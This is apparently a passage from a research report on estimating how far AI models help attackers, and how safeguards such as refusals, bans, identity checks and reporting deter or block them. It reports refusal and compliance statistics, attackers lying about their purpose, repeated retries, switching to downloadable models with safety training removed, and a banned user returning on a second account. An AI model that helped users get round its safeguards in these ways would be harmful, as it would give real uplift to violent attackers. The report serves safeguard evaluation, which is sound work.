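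| 15% | Responses that began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway |
| 17% and 42% | Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose, and when the user gave a harmless one for the same request |
| 89% and 100% | Compliance by two models whose safety training someone had removed |

The averages depend on which models are in the sample. Of the 27 models, 23 are open-weight, so anyone can download them. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving out the two without safety training would lower the 43% to about 39%. But a committed attacker would not choose a model at random. If he can run one that almost never refuses, the average refusal rate hardly affects him, although that model may be weaker and give worse advice.

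A model can respond only to the purpose a user states, and an attacker has good reason to lie about it. The 42% compliance rate is therefore a better estimate of how often a careful attacker would get help on a first request, while the 17% rate better fits an impulsive attacker who reveals his aim.

Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about blades, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Strictness about explosives makes sense, because most lone plotters who try to build bombs fail, and better advice might correct some of their mistakes. Advice on knives probably adds little to an attack that almost anyone could carry out. The low refusal rate for firearms is more worrying because, in the European data on lone actors, gun plots killed far more people on average than bomb plots.

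The benchmark understates what a persistent user can get because it stops after one response. GAO's investigators carried on after refusals and suspensions, so their results overstate what most people would get. Persistence can make a large difference. Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each attempt is independent. A user who tries once has a 20% chance of getting an answer, and one who tries five times has a 67% chance. The real figure would be lower than 67%, because a request that fails once is more likely to fail again. Each attempt also gives the company another chance to notice the user.

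### What people achieve

The trials below measure uplift in what people can do, which is what AI research usually means by "uplift", according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Estimating expected harm from that uplift requires a separate calculation.

RAND ran an early trial with models from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 teams of researchers to play groups such as a doomsday cult and plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had an AI model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

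Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations scored 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5. The lower score reflects how little use a weapon is to someone who cannot deliver it. Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to the scores, but the comparison group had only four teams, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to AI.

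*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with safety filters turned off. For eight weeks, the participants spent four hours a day on tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

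So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more AI users than internet users succeeded, so AI may have helped people make progress without helping many of them finish.

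Forecasters had expected more participants to succeed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The first figure was nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group, and the second was five times the actual rate for the AI group. Several people then lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to a post that one of the trial's authors wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

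A later analysis weakens the case for reassurance. In one of the core tasks, 56 AI users seemed to have chosen suitable materials but only 12 succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 of the 56 had used an approach that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable approach was therefore 41%, not 21%. The models had often given bad advice. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

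AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use several AI models answered about 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. The trial was not fully randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

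In one test, both groups received the most relevant scientific paper, and the AI users did no better than the others. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search for it. If so, finding sources is an important part of how AI helps novices, though errors in running the test weaken this evidence. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also report that 89.6% of AI users did not indicate any difficulty with safeguards. That figure is based mostly on what participants chose to write, so some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

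Other trials also show a difference between computer and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials since 2023. None of the three laboratory trials it covers found significant uplift, though two had ten participants or fewer. Early planning trials found none either, but a later trial of Anthropic's Opus 4 reported a 2.53-fold improvement.

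The comparison group also affects the result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial in which the AI developer compared its new model with Kimi K3, an existing model, rather than with internet access alone. That is the right comparison for estimating what a release adds to the models people can already get. But if the two models help equally, such a trial will show no uplift, even when both are much better than a search engine. Reflection's result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

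### How participants' motives distort the results

METR points out that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. One reason is that motive can distort the results in either direction.

Participants in the laboratory trial had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, while a committed attacker might work for years. Short trials therefore understate how often a persistent novice would eventually succeed. They may not understate the uplift from AI, because people without AI would also have more time. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of succeeding each month without AI and a 3% chance with it, and never gives up or gets caught. The novice would eventually succeed either way, but AI would cut the average time to success from 50 months to about 33.

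| Time spent | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4.0% | 5.9% | 1.9 points | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 38% | 52% | 14 points | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 91% | 97% | 6 points | 1.1 |

For someone who persists for two years, a two-month trial would greatly understate the difference between the chances of success with and without AI, but slightly overstate their ratio. If one step were impossible without AI, extra time would help only people with AI, so the difference would keep growing instead of shrinking after some years.

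Paying trial participants can hide another kind of uplift. Participants in the laboratory trial received an hourly wage and a bonus that probably rewarded them for staying to the end, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. A novice working alone and unpaid might give up in the second week because he has no idea what to do next. A chatbot that kept him going would make an attack more likely, but a trial that pays everyone to stay cannot detect this effect. Its estimate of uplift is therefore too low for people who might give up, though it should be about right for those who would have continued anyway.

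Trials can overstate uplift because their participants lack an attacker's commitment to a cause. Most participants in the written part of the computer trial were paid the same however well they did. Someone paid that way might guess after a few searches but readily copy an answer from a chatbot. A committed attacker without AI would search for longer, which would narrow the gap between the groups with and without AI. With AI, she would also check the answers more carefully, which would widen it again. Uplift is therefore most likely to be overstated where patient searching would find the answer, and understated where the chatbot makes mistakes that a careful user could catch.

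Participants also don't risk arrest. The laboratory trial supplied equipment and materials, so nobody had to make a suspicious purchase or work in secret. This makes success look easier than it would be for an attacker, and it exaggerates the difference AI makes unless AI helps with those obstacles too. Suppose AI doubles the chance of completing the laboratory work from 5% to 10%, but only one attacker in ten can get a laboratory and materials without being caught. AI then raises the overall chance of success by 0.5 percentage points rather than 5. Some attackers would also avoid company chatbots for fear of being reported to the police, which participants didn't have to worry about.

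Attackers may also be less skilled or less stable than the participants, 81% of whom were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, and 84% were reliable enough to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions. A deluded or isolated person would probably succeed less often. His gain from AI is harder to predict, because he has more to learn from a chatbot but is less likely to notice its errors. Hong and colleagues found no sign that reasoning ability or experience in biology changed AI's effect, but they could check this for only one task, and most participants had similarly little experience. A radicalised microbiologist would be outside the range of the trial. METR wants trials with experts to begin soon, though experts are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define.

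### A trial that varies time and incentives

A better trial would vary participants' commitment. Using harmless tasks, researchers could randomly assign people to have AI or only the internet, to work for two months or a year, and to earn an hourly wage or a large prize for success. Comparing the eight groups would show whether AI's effect grows or shrinks when people have more time and more reason to succeed. An assessor could then use the results from the groups closest to the actor in her threat model.

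Some participants should be free to leave at any time and receive money only if they succeed. Researchers could then measure when each person quits. If half the internet group had left after two months but half the AI group were still working after five, that would be direct evidence that AI increases persistence.

Researchers could simulate the risk of punishment by giving participants $1,000 at the start and taking it back if a monitor caught them asking a chatbot about a forbidden but harmless subject. Losing $1,000 is much less serious than going to prison, though, and a prize doesn't motivate people the way a cause does. Hobbyists who already care about finishing a difficult project would come closer to an ideological attacker's commitment, and researchers could recruit them without involving extremists.

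The main obstacle is the number of participants required. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, researchers need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Eight groups would need more than 3,400 people, while the laboratory trial had 153 and cost $1.9 million. Counting how many steps people complete, instead of only whether they finish, would reduce the number needed.

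A year-long trial would also test models that were outdated by the time it ended. Four leading models came out during the laboratory trial, and METR proposes running a new trial about every six months. Researchers could run long trials less often, estimate how time and incentives change AI's effect, and use that estimate to adjust the results of short trials with newer models. They would have to repeat the long trials once AI agents could do most of the work, because the user's persistence would then matter less.

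## Calculating uplift separately for each kind of actor

Trials show what people achieve with AI in a fixed time, but expected harm also depends on how long real attackers would keep working. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines both factors in a model of uplift. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to develop the safety case, says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the model estimates how far safeguards "actually dissuade real-world misuse".

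### From time spent to expected harm

Experts begin with a curve that gives a novice's chance of success after any amount of work. They draw one curve for a world without the assistant and, using tests of its capabilities, another for the assistant without safeguards. They also estimate how long novices would be willing to work, how many attempts there are in a year and how much harm a success would do. Expected yearly harm is then:

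**a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the harm per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how common it is for novices to spend that long. The integral averages the chance of success over all lengths of time, weighting each by the share of novices who spend that long.

The weighting matters because a few patient people can account for most of the successes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, draws on a survey of 68 experts and forecasters. The median respondent gave someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering a 0.8% chance of making a virus in a laboratory after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after twelve. The few people who would keep trying for a year account for 63% of the predicted successes.

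Safeguards enter the model as a delay. A red team, meaning people whom the developer pays to get round the safeguards, works through a set of harmful requests while the developer records their progress over time. Testers who would have lost their accounts keep them, but the developer adds the time that replacing a banned account would take. If a novice needs answers to *r* requests, can use *Q* of them a month, and loses *E(r)* months to the safeguards, then:

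**chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) months = chance without safeguards after r/Q months**

Suppose she needs 90 answers and can use one a day. Without safeguards, this takes three months. If getting round the safeguards takes another two months, her chance of success after five months is the same as it would have been after three months without them.

Uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The printed formula for harm with no assistant contains the curve for the assistant without safeguards. This must be a misprint, because the paper defines a separate baseline curve.)

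Clymer and colleagues also simulated the release of a method that defeats the safeguards completely. With their example inputs, three months passed before expected harm exceeded the acceptable level, so a developer who fixed the problem within one month would have acted in time. This period could be shorter with committed actors, because more of them would already be well into an attempt when the safeguards failed.

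### Where motive enters

In this model, safeguards reduce harm only because some people give up before they finish. Safeguards would only delay someone who never gave up. Two people with equal skill have the same chance of success after a given amount of time, but their motives affect how long they keep trying. Motive therefore affects the model mainly through the time distribution, *f(t)*, although it can also change the number of attempts and the harm per success.

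Clymer and colleagues rely on experts in threat modelling, not records of real attackers, to estimate this distribution, and they use one distribution for a single pool of novices. A novice is an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Neither definition includes motive. One distribution could still give the right total if the experts allowed for enough very patient people, but it would not show which group the safeguards had failed to stop.

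### Two groups with the same skill

The invented example below divides the pool by motive. The share of each group still working after *t* months is:

**exp(−t/m)**

Here *m* is the average number of months before someone gives up, and exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. The value of *m* is 1 for profit-seekers and 6 for ideological actors. A simplifying assumption is that everyone who works for long enough succeeds. The task takes 12 months without AI, 3 months with unrestricted AI and 5 months with safeguards.

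| | Profit-seekers | Ideological actors |
|---|---|---|
| Finish without AI | 0.0006% | 13.5% |
| Finish with unrestricted AI | 5.0% | 60.7% |
| Finish with AI and safeguards | 0.7% | 43.5% |
| Increase from unrestricted AI | About 8,100 times | 4.5 times |
| Reduction from safeguards | 86% | 28% |

AI saves every actor nine months. That is nine times as long as the average profit-seeker will work (one month) and 1.5 times as long as the average ideological actor will (six months), so the increases are factors of exp(9), or about 8,100, and exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The two-month delay from safeguards is twice as long as the average profit-seeker will work, but only a third as long as the average ideological actor will.

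Now suppose that 1,000 profit-seekers and 10 ideological actors start the task each year.

| Situation | Profit-seekers who finish | Ideological actors who finish | Ideological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.006 | 1.4 | 99.5% |
| Unrestricted AI | 49.8 | 6.1 | 11% |
| Safeguards add 2 months | 6.7 | 4.3 | 39% |
| Safeguards add 3 months | 2.5 | 3.7 | 60% |
| Safeguards add 6 months | 0.1 | 2.2 | 95% |

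With the two-month delay, the safeguards cut successful attacks from about 56 a year to 11. Ideological actors make up 1% of the people who start but 39% of those who still succeed. Their share grows as the safeguards cause more delay, because each extra month removes 63% of the remaining profit-seekers but only 15% of the remaining ideological actors. They become the majority once the task takes more than about five and a half months.

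An assessor could instead pool all 1,010 people and use their average persistence, 1.05 months. For the two-month delay, she would get 8.6 successes a year, not far from the correct 11. For the six-month delay, she would get 0.2 instead of 2.4, and her baseline would be 0.01 instead of 1.4. She would conclude that strong safeguards had almost eliminated the risk and that nearly all of the original risk came from AI.

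### Relative and absolute uplift

The 8,100-fold increase is a *relative uplift*, the result with AI divided by the result without it. *Absolute uplift* is the difference between the two. Relative uplift can be enormous when the baseline is close to zero, as it is here. Without AI, the 1,000 profit-seekers who start each year would produce one success about every 160 years.

Relative and absolute uplift can rank groups differently when the groups differ in skill. Suppose the ideological actors have no useful training and need twice as long as the skilled ones, so the task takes them 24 months without AI, 6 with unrestricted AI and 10 with safeguards. The shares who finish are then 1.8%, 36.8% and 18.9%. Unrestricted AI multiplies their successes by about 20, compared with 4.5 for the skilled ideological actors, but it adds only 35 percentage points to their chance of finishing, compared with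 47 for the skilled group. An assessor who ranked groups by relative uplift would therefore put the unskilled group first, although it is less dangerous. With safeguards, ten unskilled people would carry out 1.9 attacks a year and ten skilled people 4.3.

With the skilled group's times, absolute uplift from safeguarded AI is largest, at about 31 percentage points, for people who give up after eight months on average, not for the most determined. Less patient people mostly quit even with AI, and more patient people would often have succeeded without it. The model also leaves out the time that AI saves, even if an attacker uses that time to attack again.

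Righetti's figures show a similar reversal between levels of education. He estimates that a hypothetical AI able to coach people through laboratory work would raise the share who could make a virus from about 20% to 40% among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and from about 1% to 11% among people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. The relative uplift is much larger for the bachelor's group, but the absolute uplift per person is twice as large for the doctorate group. The order reverses again once group size is included. About 150,000 people with such doctorates could afford the equipment, compared with 20 million with the bachelor's degrees, so the AI would add roughly 30,000 capable people with doctorates and 2 million with bachelor's degrees. These estimates do not cover how many of them would ever want to use that ability.

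An assessment should report both relative and absolute uplift, along with the baseline, because each measure can mislead. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* describes a small survey about AI that could help moderately skilled attackers build the hardest part of a data-destroying worm. The median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when respondents assumed this ability was widely available. A reader given only the multiple could not tell whether the damage had risen by millions or billions of dollars.

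### Attackers whom AI draws in

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year. If AI makes more people think an attack is worth trying, the assessor also needs a success rate for these newcomers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) give newcomers a separate success rate in an illustrative model of cyberattacks. They assumed the model's inputs rather than measuring them.

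One row of that model covers attacks on well-defended organisations through previously unknown software flaws. In it, attackers make 2,500 attempts a year without AI, 20% of which succeed, and each success causes $50 million in harm. AI adds 125 attempts, mostly by less skilled people who fail. Anterola and colleagues therefore give the extra attempts a success rate of 1%, which adds about $60 million in yearly harm, compared with $1.25 billion at the existing attackers' 20% rate.

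Newcomers with AI can also succeed more often than existing attackers did without it. In the row for phishing (fraudulent messages that steal people's passwords), 10% of existing attempts succeed, compared with 12% of newcomers' attempts, which add $19.2 billion. This total leaves out any improvement by existing attackers. If AI raised their success rate to 12% as well, they would add another $16 billion. Newcomers and existing attackers who adopt AI therefore need separate rows.

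In the two-group example, suppose AI leads 20 more ideological actors to start each year. They are unskilled, so the task takes them 10 months with safeguards in place. They are also less committed and give up after 3 months on average. Only 3.6% of them finish, or about 0.7 a year. An assessor who applied the original group's 43.5% completion rate to them would expect 8.7 a year. All 0.7 count as uplift, because none of these people would have started without AI.

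Newcomers also lower the average success rate, which can hide an increase in attacks. About 17% of the 30 ideological actors now finish, only slightly more than the 13.5% of the original ten who would have finished without AI. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting efficacy uplift and volume uplift as separate ratios. Here the ratios are 1.25 and 3, which multiply to a 3.7-fold increase in successful attacks.

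### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose assumptions that overstate the risk, which is reasonable for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. But these assumptions can distort comparisons between groups, because they may overstate one group's risk much more than the other's.

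The exponential form is the least realistic part of the two-group example because it implies that people are equally likely to quit in any month, however much work they have done. Righetti's curve for would-be bioterrorists falls much more slowly. Of those who work for at least one month, he estimates that 32% continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for twelve and 4% for twenty-four, so the share roughly halves whenever the time doubles. An exponential curve that matched his figure at three months would leave only 0.2% at twelve months. On his curve, shortening the task from twelve months to three quadruples the number of successes, and lengthening it again to five months then removes about 40% of them.

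His curve is also uncertain. The case studies he used suggest that 5% to 25% of plotters would still be working after two years, while the survey suggests about 1%. His own 90% range is 1% to 20%.

If the decline among profit-seekers were slower, with one in 100 as persistent as the ideological actors, unrestricted AI would multiply the group's successes by about 41 instead of 8,100. Safeguards would still cut those successes by 80%, compared with 86% before. The 8,100 figure therefore depends mostly on the chosen curve, while the effect of the safeguards on profit-seekers is fairly robust to this change.

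The example also assumes that persistence doesn't depend on skill or progress. Righetti likewise uses one persistence curve for every level of education, but he suggests that experts may try for longer because they expect to succeed. If he is right, skilled people are both faster and more persistent, and a calculation that includes only their speed understates their share of the risk.

Progress could also change how long attackers persist. If early success with AI raised profit-seekers' average persistence from 1 month to 1.5, the share who finish using unrestricted AI would rise from 5.0% to 13.5%. Repeated refusals could instead discourage attackers. If they cut ideological actors' average persistence from 6 months to 4, the share who finish using AI with safeguards would fall from 43.5% to 28.7%. Clymer and colleagues include neither effect in their model, because they assume that AI affects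 risk only through the time an attack takes.

Counting successes also treats every attack as equally harmful. With the two-month delay, ideological actors account for more than half of the remaining harm if each of their attacks does at least 1.6 times as much damage as a profit-seeker's. If they held back to protect bystanders and each attack did half as much damage as a profit-seeker's, their share of the harm would fall from 39% to 24%.

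Counting people inconsistently can cause a less obvious error. The 1,000 profit-seekers in the example include everyone who starts, but only 63% of them would last the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues require for an attempt, compared with 93% of the ideological actors. An assessor who multiplied a count of such attempts by the example's success rates would understate the profit-seekers' successes by more than a third.

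### Reporting a range

Changing one input at a time is one way to find out which guesses matter. In the table below, uplift is the number of extra successful attacks per year with safeguarded AI, compared with no AI.

| Input | Range tried | Uplift from profit-seekers | Uplift from ideological actors | Ideological share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 6.7 | 3.0 | 39% |
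| Ideological actors who start each year | 3 to 30 | 6.7 | 0.9 to 9.0 | 16% to 66% |
| Ideological actors' average persistence | 3 to 12 months | 6.7 | 1.7 to 3.1 | 22% to 49% |
| Profit-seekers' average persistence | 0.5 to 2 months | 0.05 to 80 | 3.0 | 99% to 5% |
| Time needed with safeguards | 4 to 8 months | 18 to 0.3 | 3.8 to 1.3 | 22% to 89% |

The result depends most on how long profit-seekers persist on average. A change of a few weeks can make ideological actors either nearly all of the remaining problem or a small part of it. The uplift from ideological actors varies much less, from about one to nine attacks a year. An assessor could report that range with some confidence while admitting that she does not know which group is the larger threat.

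Changing one input at a time does not show what happens when several guesses are wrong together. Setting every input for the ideological actors to its least or most favourable value gives an uplift range of 0.15 to 11.5 attacks a year, but the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a value for every input from its range, calculating the result, and repeating these steps thousands of times. Murray and colleagues did this for each expert's estimates and pooled the results. They found that no single factor explained most of the uncertainty, and that the ranges generally widened as AI became more capable.

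A simulated range looks narrower or wider depending on how much of it the assessor reports. Murray and colleagues report the average and the middle half of the simulated results, while Righetti reports the median and a 90% range. He estimates that AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without that AI and 0.15% to 13% with it.

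The overlap between these ranges does not mean that the AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, is common to both estimates. To find the range for uplift, an assessor should calculate the risk with and without AI in every draw, using the same values for whatever AI does not change, and then report the range of the differences.

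A single estimate can conceal a large disagreement. Anterola and colleagues leave simulation to later work and rely on single estimates. They used two methods to estimate the success rate of attacks that take over a company's network. Testing an AI system in a simulated network gave 60%, and multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gave 8.4%. Using the 60% rate, they estimated the added harm from ransomware against large companies at $12 billion a year. The 8.4% rate would have given less than $2 billion.

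Simulation also cannot restore a distinction the assessor left out. If every draw gives all attackers the same persistence, the final range may be very wide yet include no case where safeguards stop most profit-seekers but few ideological actors. Each draw should therefore use a separate persistence value for each group, and the assessor should report each group's baseline and uplift before adding the groups' figures together.

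## Choosing safeguards that work against committed actors

The threat of a long prison sentence deters only people who want to avoid prison, while a locked chemical store stops anyone without a key. Most safeguards on AI systems work partly by deterring attackers and partly by blocking them, so an assessor has to work out how much of each safeguard's effect depends on what the attacker fears.

### Punishment and poor odds

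In the earlier payoff example, an attack cost $100,000 and the ideological actor valued success at $5 million. If she ignores punishment, doubling the penalty does not affect her decision. But if a safeguard cut her chance of success with AI from 15% to 1%, her expected payoff would fall to −$50,000 and she would not attack. She breaks even at a 2% chance of success, while a profit-seeker who faces no penalty breaks even at 10%, so a safeguard has to lower the chance of success much further to deter her. It would not deter someone who would attack at any odds, but it would make that person more likely to fail.

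Research on terrorism in the 1970s and 1980s broadly supports making attacks harder rather than threatening punishment. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) found that metal detectors in airports were more successful than better security for American embassies, President Reagan's "get-tough" laws on terrorism, or the American air strike on Libya in 1986. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (1990), by the same economists, found no discernible effect from international agreements against terrorism.

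Legal threats may still have some effect. START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks* found that metal detectors and legal measures reduced hijackings, but not other kinds of attack. Many hijackers at the time hoped to land somewhere and avoid punishment, so this result may not apply to people who expect to die.

Prosecution can also stop an ideological actor who does not fear it. A supplier or a friend may refuse to help her because they want to stay out of prison, or police may arrest her before the attack.

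### Cost, delay and refusals

An extortionist compares the cost of an attack with the ransom he expects, so each extra dollar makes the attack a little less attractive. The campaigner in the actor profile values success at millions of dollars, so a safeguard that raised the cost from $10,000 to $25,000 would hardly affect her wish to attack. It would still stop her, because she has only $20,000.

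Delay drives away profit-seekers much faster than ideological actors, as the uplift calculation showed, but it also gives other people time to notice a plot. At the 5% monthly chance of discovery used earlier, a three-month delay gives a 14% chance that somebody finds the plotter in that time, even if he would never give up. Delay is therefore more useful against committed actors when someone is looking for them.

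A determined user can respond to a refusal by lying about their purpose or trying another chatbot, so refusals alone probably work best on people acting on impulse. But each refusal also gives the developer a chance to notice the user. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of bringing the account to a human reviewer. Someone who gives up after two refusals has a 4% chance of review, while someone who continues through 100 has an 87% chance. A developer that doesn't record refused requests loses this advantage over persistent users.

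In the example system that Clymer and colleagues describe, filters log every request they block. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. If a user's record is serious enough, a human reviews it and reports the user to the authorities.

### Identity checks and bans

A ban achieves little if the user can quickly open another account. Clymer and colleagues therefore combine bans with an identity check, such as a government login service, so that a banned novice would struggle to return and would probably arouse suspicion by trying.

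Identity checks are more useful against ideological actors when the developer also bans suspicious users. In the opening example, the check alone deterred extortionists but not campaigners. Adding bans would stop some campaigners too, because even those willing to go to prison need an account.

Organised groups can get round the check more easily. Boko Haram's teams had spare accounts and foreign trainers who helped set them up, and a government can give its hackers as many identities as they need. A banned user also learns that the company has noticed her. If she moves to a model that nobody monitors, the company can no longer see what she is planning.

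### When attackers switch methods

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes, who applied Becker's theory of crime to hijacking, found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. He did not measure what would-be hijackers did instead, so screening may have been less successful than it looks.

Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how the number of attacks of each type changed after each of six policies began. Their statistical model allowed the number of attacks of each type to depend on earlier numbers of every type. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. According to *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama account of Enders's work,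 the substitution was one for one, so the total number of terrorist incidents did not change.

Motive may explain why Landes's result looks so much better. Some American hijackers of the time wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and someone trying to reach Cuba had no reason to kidnap an ambassador instead. Terrorists who hijacked planes for hostages and publicity could get both in other ways, such as kidnapping.

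A one-for-one switch can still reduce harm if the new method is less deadly. The effect of blocking an attempt is:

**deaths prevented = a − s × b**

Here *a* is the expected number of deaths from an attempt using the blocked method, *b* is the expected number from an attempt using the new method, and *s* is the share of attackers who switch. The biological attack in the table below is invented and has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people. The other figures come from the European data on lone actors and allow for plots that never became attacks.

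| Blocked method | New method | *a* | *b* | Share who must switch to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Gun | 100 | 6.65 | Impossible, even if everyone switches |
| Gun | Knife | 6.65 | 0.33 | Impossible, even if everyone switches |
| Bomb | Gun | 0.26 | 6.65 | 4% |
| Bomb, with AI advice that triples deaths | Gun | 0.77 | 6.65 | 12% |

Substitution is therefore a weak objection to safeguards on biological weapons, though an assessor should still subtract the deaths from conventional attacks that replace biological ones. It is a stronger objection to safeguards on bombs. Assessors should not take the 4% literally, because Breivik's shootings raise the average for guns and many European bomb plotters may have chosen bombs because they could not get guns. But the figure suggests that developers should make their models at least as strict about acquiring firearms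 as about explosives. The models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark were less strict about firearms.

Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack rise and fall together, so a safeguard against one type can also reduce another. For example, if an armed group pays for bombings with ransoms, making kidnapping harder may also reduce bombings.

### Models that anyone can download

For many users, the easiest switch is to another AI model. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids the company's identity checks, bans and reports to police, and other people may already have removed its training to refuse. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back.

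A company's safeguards can remove only the part of the uplift that an attacker cannot get elsewhere. Suppose a plot has a 20% chance of killing someone if the plotter uses no AI, 26% if he uses the best downloadable model, and 30% if he uses the best company-run model. If the company blocks every harmful request and a committed plotter always switches to the downloadable model, his chance falls from 30% to 26%, so the safeguards remove four of the ten points of uplift. If only one in four impulsive plotters switches and the rest continue without AI, their average chance falls to 21.5%, a reduction of 8.5 points.

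If the downloadable model became as good as the company's, the safeguards would do nothing against the committed plotters but would still remove 7.5 points for the impulsive ones. Company safeguards can therefore be useful even when unrestricted models exist, but an assessor should not count on them to stop someone who is determined to find one.

Clymer and colleagues' safety case does not cover downloadable models or the argument that such models might offset their dangers by making society more resilient. That argument seems strongest for cyberattacks, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. It is harder to see how a downloadable model would protect people from a mass shooting.

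### Restricted tools and materials

A developer can offer its most capable tools only to approved users. If it approves people by their qualifications, it keeps out most novices but admits skilled people who want to cause harm. The radicalised microbiologist in Zhang's attacker profiles could well pass such a check. Requiring an employer or colleague to approve each project would be a better test, because a lone actor would have to deceive someone who understands the work. This requirement would mainly burden independent researchers and people in small laboratories.

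Controls on dangerous materials work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, and they can become more valuable as AI spreads knowledge. Suppose 1,000 people want to build a weapon, 1% of them know how, and 10% can get the materials. On average, one person can build it. If AI raises the share who know how to 50%, 50 people can. A control that cuts access to materials from 10% to 2% would stop fewer than one of these people before AI and 40 afterwards.

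Material controls can also affect people who do not fear punishment itself, as Aum Shinrikyo's avoidance of legitimate suppliers suggests. But they do little against attacks with knives or vehicles, so they are not enough to protect people from conventional attacks as well.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Reporting a user to the police can work even if the user does not fear arrest, because it gives someone else a chance to intervene. OpenAI did not report the user in the best-known case that tests when a company should do so.

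On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before killing herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account. Human reviewers examined it, and the company banned the account but did not alert the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter after the shooting that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. Employees had debated whether to contact the police, according to a report cited by CGTN (2026).

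The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. O'Leary describes this as a failure of the system for detecting repeat offenders, which implies that she opened the second account after the ban.

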